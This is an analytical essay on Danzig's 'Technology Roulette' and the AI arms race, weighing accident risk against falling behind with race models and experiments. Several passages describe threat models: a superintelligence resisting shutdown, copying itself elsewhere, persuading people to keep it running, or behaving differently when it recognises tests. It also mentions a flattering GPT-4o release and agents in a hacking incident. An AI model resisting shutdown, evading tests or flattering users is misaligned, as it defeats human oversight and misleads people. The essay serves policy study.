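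To support that second number, writers on superintelligence have to show that an AI system could acquire goals its makers did not intend, become capable enough to defeat attempts to correct it, and do both before anyone stopped it. Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence of unintended behaviour, including investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But people could investigate and report on that incident, so it is a better example of the kind of failure Danzig describes than of a permanent one. Rendall and colleagues rely mainly on theory and expert opinion for the rest of the argument. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

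Danzig's premise about opacity applies readily to superintelligence, since engineers cannot read a system's goals from its behaviour. He worried that no test could reproduce an enemy's secret tactics. If a system can recognise tests, even a perfect imitation of the battlefield might not reveal how it would act in a real conflict.

Danzig's premise about deterrence needs a new justification, because a superintelligence that resisted shutdown would be doing something much more like making a decision than having an accident. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and AI, in which each side might have reason to strike first. Deterrence would probably still fail, but the reason would be that the system could block anything people threatened to do.

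Of Danzig's points, the one about proliferation fits the argument about superintelligence worst. If superintelligence spread as quickly as Danzig expects new technologies to spread, no state would keep a decisive advantage for long, and the main reason to race would disappear. Katzke and Futerman partly agree, since they think spies might steal an American system and erase the lead. But their scenario of a single overwhelming system requires that nobody catch up in time.

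### Planning for recovery

Danzig's advice to plan for accidents assumes that people will survive them to carry out the plan. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. An off switch like the one in the Stuxnet worm would not be enough, because a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running.

Stix and colleagues would intervene earlier, by giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task and having governments prepare emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that a trigger could cause a permanent loss of control. That trigger could be an ordinary malfunction, even if engineers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. If so, the everyday accidents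 Danzig warns about matter to the largest risk too, and society would have to prevent a trigger indefinitely.

Recovery still makes sense for everything short of that. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for putting resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Both proposals came from RAND, where Danzig sits on the board. Their emphasis resembles his, but the shared institution is weak evidence that it came from him.

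### Would superintelligence arrive all at once?

In July 2025 Danzig told ChinaTalk that he was "skeptical about the concept of AGI and even superintelligence". He expected AI to advance quickly in some abilities and slowly in others, and did not expect superintelligence to arrive like the Messiah and sweep away everything before it. People and institutions would still have to absorb it. If he is right, the sudden jump that *The Manhattan Trap* describes is unlikely, and so is the decisive advantage that depends on it.

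AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* takes this doubt further and rejects the idea of a critical point after which people could no longer stay in control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that the speed of progress is strictly limited. Danzig is less certain than either. Near the end of the same interview, he allowed that AI might improve itself and so enlarge a leader's advantage, and said he found this hard to weigh. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a process are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

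Even if AI progresses gradually, people could still lose control of it permanently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a slower route, in which armed forces hand over one task after another to AI until their operations are too complex for people to oversee. Each step might look like a manageable problem of the kind Danzig described. Danzig also warned that a country that depends on a technology may be unable to regain control of it. The paper suggests that each country might therefore insist on human control of its adversaries' weapons as well as its own.

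Such control mattered in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Danzig would expect few officers to have good grounds for overruling a machine, but Petrov's case shows that a great deal can depend on those few.

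## The objection that falling behind costs more

Danzig accepts technological superiority as a goal, but he describes the risks of pursuing it in far more detail than the risks of losing it. "Technology Roulette" has no comparable account of defeat, of a rival strong enough to dictate terms without a war, or of a world in which the least careful country sets the pace of development.

The objection is that countries recover from most accidents but may not recover from losing a war. If a country goes slowly, the technology will still be developed, but a rival will have it first. Danzig himself expects most other owners to have lower safety standards than the United States. If he is right, an American slowdown could lead to more accidents as well as reduce American power.

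Some of Danzig's evidence supports this objection. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites his report when noting that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, while the armed forces were rapidly changing their aircraft. Few people would conclude that the United States should have modernised more slowly while it was fighting Germany and Japan.

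No published critique seems to make this case against Danzig by name. The officials and scholars who argue for speed oppose caution in general rather than his report in particular.

### Officials who feared being late

In December 2020 the US Air Force used an AI program to control the sensors on a U-2 reconnaissance plane in flight. William Roper, the service's acquisitions chief, said in the Air Force's *AI Copilot* that failing to realise AI's full potential would mean "ceding decision advantage to our adversaries".

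Roper gave his reasons to reporters the same week, in a session transcribed by the Defense Writers Group (2020). He said China had more people and more science graduates, so the United States had to be more agile. Pentagon meetings about rival technologies had often ended with the reassurance that American operators had more experience. Roper thought AI might be the first technology to undercut that advantage, because it makes decisions so quickly. This argument is more persuasive than a general fear of losing, because he identified a specific American advantage and explained how it could disappear. He called the Defense Department "woefully behind" and said it also had to learn how to break an enemy's AI.

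Roper did not propose to skip the tests. The Air Force can fly experimental equipment once under a waiver, but it has to complete full testing and certification before leaving it with troops. For one new communications network, his staff started that process during prototyping instead of afterwards. Danzig would have little reason to object to saving time this way. But Roper also reported that the network had helped complete "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, in seconds instead of minutes. A person who has only seconds to approve a strike is unlikely to notice a computer's mistake.

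Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which reported in March 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, the commission wanted the country to be ready by 2025 and said the country "must act now to field AI systems".

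The commissioners knew the case for caution. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Jason Matheny, whose checklist Danzig had reproduced, and Robert Work, who had asked what to do about rivals' faster automated weapons, as members. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had chapters on the risks of AI-enabled warfare and on establishing justified confidence in AI systems. Klare's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021) drew attention to the commission's work on these risks. The commission apparently thought the country could move quickly and manage the risks, which is close to Danzig's position, though it emphasized speed where he emphasized risk.

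Others argue that caution about AI could itself lead to defeat. In a short story in War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, Chinese forces lure an American division into an ambush and destroy it. The article attributes such a defeat to the "Skynet" effect, a fear of AI that American officers took from the *Terminator* films. The story makes defeat easy to imagine, as Arnold and Toner's story of a missile-defence error did for accidents, but neither story is evidence of how likely such events are.

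### Would a faster race be safer?

In the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed by arguing that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know little about what their rivals can do. Her argument does not rely on the fear of defeat. She says this uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, and a state may decide that striking early is safer than waiting. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI, once it arrives, could make miscalculation rarer by forecasting, for instance, how a blockade would affect each side. If rivals' forecasts roughly agreed, their diplomats would have a shared basis for negotiation.

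Her argument requires a race that is both fast and visible. She assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and computing power, but admits that a state that disclosed its progress might lose out to one that hid it. A closer race would make hiding more tempting. The nuclear example also supports her argument less than it seems to, because arming faster did not make the superpowers safer. They set up a hotline after the Cuban crisis frightened them.

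Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed is dangerous in itself. One of his fears is a "flash war" between automated systems, which a hotline might be too slow to stop. But he concedes much of the objection. He expects competition to make the consequences of delay "intolerable" for a state that is more cautious than its rivals. He therefore wants common safety standards, which inspectors could partly verify by tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. He thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on some standards, since neither wants the other to completely lose control of its AI.

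Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short even without a race, so states have little to gain by hurrying through it and could lose what time they have for testing.

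### Danzig's urgency in 2025

Danzig's 2018 recommendations partly answer the objection, because most of them would barely slow the United States down. A contingency plan, a hotline or an off switch requires money and attention but rarely adds a year of delay. The objection is stronger against Scharre, who sees haste as the real danger and relies more on testing. But some safeguards would cause a country to lose its lead, and Danzig offers no rule for deciding when to accept that.

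Danzig himself argued for speed in 2025. In his RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now* (Danzig, 2025), he warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for the effect of AI on cybersecurity. He told ChinaTalk that the Defense Department didn't need a wake-up call about AI but needed to "get out of bed".

Danzig illustrated the drawback of waiting with an episode from the 1990s, when he was Under Secretary of the Navy and wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that worked against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate whom he had brought in to advise, told them that no such vaccine was coming.

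Danzig's reason for hurrying is specific to software. AI can help people find flaws in a program, whether they want to repair them or exploit them. A country that gets the best tools first can repair its systems before its opponents have tools good enough to attack them. This advantage is significant, though Danzig calls it perishable because the opponents will catch up.

The checklist in "Technology Roulette" (2018) counted a short-lived first-mover advantage against a new weapon, but in 2025 Danzig treated it as a reason to hurry. These positions are consistent if the benefits of moving first last after rivals catch up. Once a rival copies a missile, the inventor has lost its advantage and faces a new danger, whereas software flaws that the inventor has found and repaired with a new tool stay repaired even after a rival copies the tool. Quick repairs also reduce the risk of sabotage, which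 Danzig counted in 2018 as a form of losing control.

Danzig sees another advantage in getting there first, which is harder to reconcile with the 2018 report. A country could plant exploits in its opponents' software to deter them from attacking. An opponent that discovered an exploit could not easily tell whether it was meant to deter an attack or prepare for one. The advantage is also perishable, which gives the country that holds it a reason to use it early. Danzig still worried about this kind of confusion. He said in the interview that if an AI system launched a cyberattack, he would not know whether it was deliberate, a machine that had gone wrong, or something like an escape from a biological laboratory. He also said that competition might lead to "all kinds of bad acts" by people who were paranoid about their rivals, but added that "paranoid" might be the wrong word, because they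 might be right.

Danzig's later work therefore fits his earlier view where speed helps a country defend itself, but is harder to reconcile with it where speed means new ways to attack. Others now share his urgency about defence. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months.

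### A toy calculation

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about speed if they weigh an accident and a defeat differently. All the figures in the following example are invented.

| | Chance of a grave accident | Chance of falling behind | Expected loss if each costs 100 | Expected loss if the accident costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fast | 10% | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| Moving slowly | 4% | 20% | 24 | 28 |

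Moving slowly lowers the risk of an accident by 6 points but raises the risk of falling behind by 10, so the country should move slowly only if an accident would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as falling behind.

The answer also depends on the probabilities. If each loss costs 100 but the chance of an accident when moving fast is 15% instead of 10%, the expected loss rises from 20 to 25, and moving slowly is better. Without figures for the first column, Danzig's argument can show that accidents matter, but not that a country should slow down. His opponents similarly lack figures for the second column.

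A rival's reaction could also add those five points. Suppose the rival hurries only if America does, and its hurried systems add five points to the risk of an accident that harms both countries. The total is then 25 points for moving fast and 24 for moving slowly. If the rival would hurry anyway, the five points apply in both cases, and the totals are 25 for moving fast and 29 for moving slowly. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether American restraint would slow anyone else down.

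How much harm falling behind does depends on how long a rival's lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary leads in AGI from self-reinforcing ones. Danzig expects gaps to be short, but says even a short one can be critical if the leader knows how to use it. Jackson's 2026 paper for RAND suggests that a country that adopts AI later but manages its risks better could even overtake the early leader, if AI accidents are common and damaging enough. Frelinger and Mueller focus instead on what states believe. They argue that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI can drive an all-out race, which is itself dangerous for the United States.

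### When a lagging state cuts corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe tried to work out which races are the most dangerous. Their paper, a preliminary draft, cites "Technology Roulette" twice, for the wartime aviation deaths and for the point that people may have no time to stop a fast-moving AI. Their model, however, comes from research on arms races and patents.

In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, and each gradually learns more about it. In every round, a state can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it safely, unless its rival wins first. The winner loses nothing, each state loses 1 in a disaster, and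 a defeated state loses an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it gambles, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing anyway. If the harm of disaster is 1 and the harm of defeat is *e*, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6*e* from gambling and *e* from waiting. The laggard should gamble if defeat is more than a quarter as bad as disaster. If poor technology cuts its chance of winning to 2%, defeat must be more than about 83% as bad as disaster. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it sees defeat as very bad and has a real chance of winning.

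A hostile laggard with a chance of winning may become safer by catching up, since it can then compete using a version of the technology it understands better, and the shared risk falls. But a laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind to have a chance, will wait, and it may start to take risks only once it draws level, so the shared risk rises as the gap closes. Therefore, neither a close race nor a clear American lead is always safer.

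The model assumes that a shared disaster is worse than defeat, which many of Danzig's opponents would dispute. If defeat were as bad as disaster, the laggard in the simplified case would gamble on even the smallest chance of winning. A state whose officials consider defeat the worst outcome is therefore the most reckless kind in the model, and their counterparts in Beijing may think the same way.

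*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that improvements in safety can encourage states to use technology they would otherwise have left alone. In one of the draft's examples, defeat is 30% as bad as disaster. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each use, both states can hold back from it. When researchers reduce that chance to below about 17%, both states use it at every stage, and the overall risk can be higher than before. The safety help that Danzig recommends giving rivals may therefore do harm if it makes a weapon somewhat safer but not safe enough. This danger is smaller between bitter enemies, since they may already be using the weapon.

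*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a related model in which races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Exaggerating the value of being first is therefore risky, even for a government that sincerely wants to avoid defeat.

### Evidence since 2018

*Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of software in military accidents, supports Danzig on design. It cannot settle whether caution is worth the risk of falling behind, since it leaves out wars that countries lost or avoided because of how quickly they adopted new software.

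Brundage offers evidence that competition already shortens testing at AI companies. Leading developers had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were typically reporting days or weeks of outside testing. Brundage acknowledges that better safety procedures explain some of the change, but companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. This evidence does not show that armed forces behave the same way, but they increasingly depend on these companies for AI.

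Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the fear of falling behind in an experiment with 338 people. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

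The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but they were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. The evidence for this last pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of their analysis but not in another. The setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas Danzig worries about accidents that cross borders.

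Evidence about the size of leads can support either side. In 2025 Danzig pointed to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as examples of how quickly followers appear. If rivals are only months behind, the United States could lose its lead during a long pause, as his opponents fear. But a short lead also leaves less time to benefit from the risks taken to win it, and theft could shorten it further. Brundage cites a RAND study which found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled state hackers. A company would lose some time by delaying a model to secure it, but if it released the model unsecured, its rivals might get the same model.
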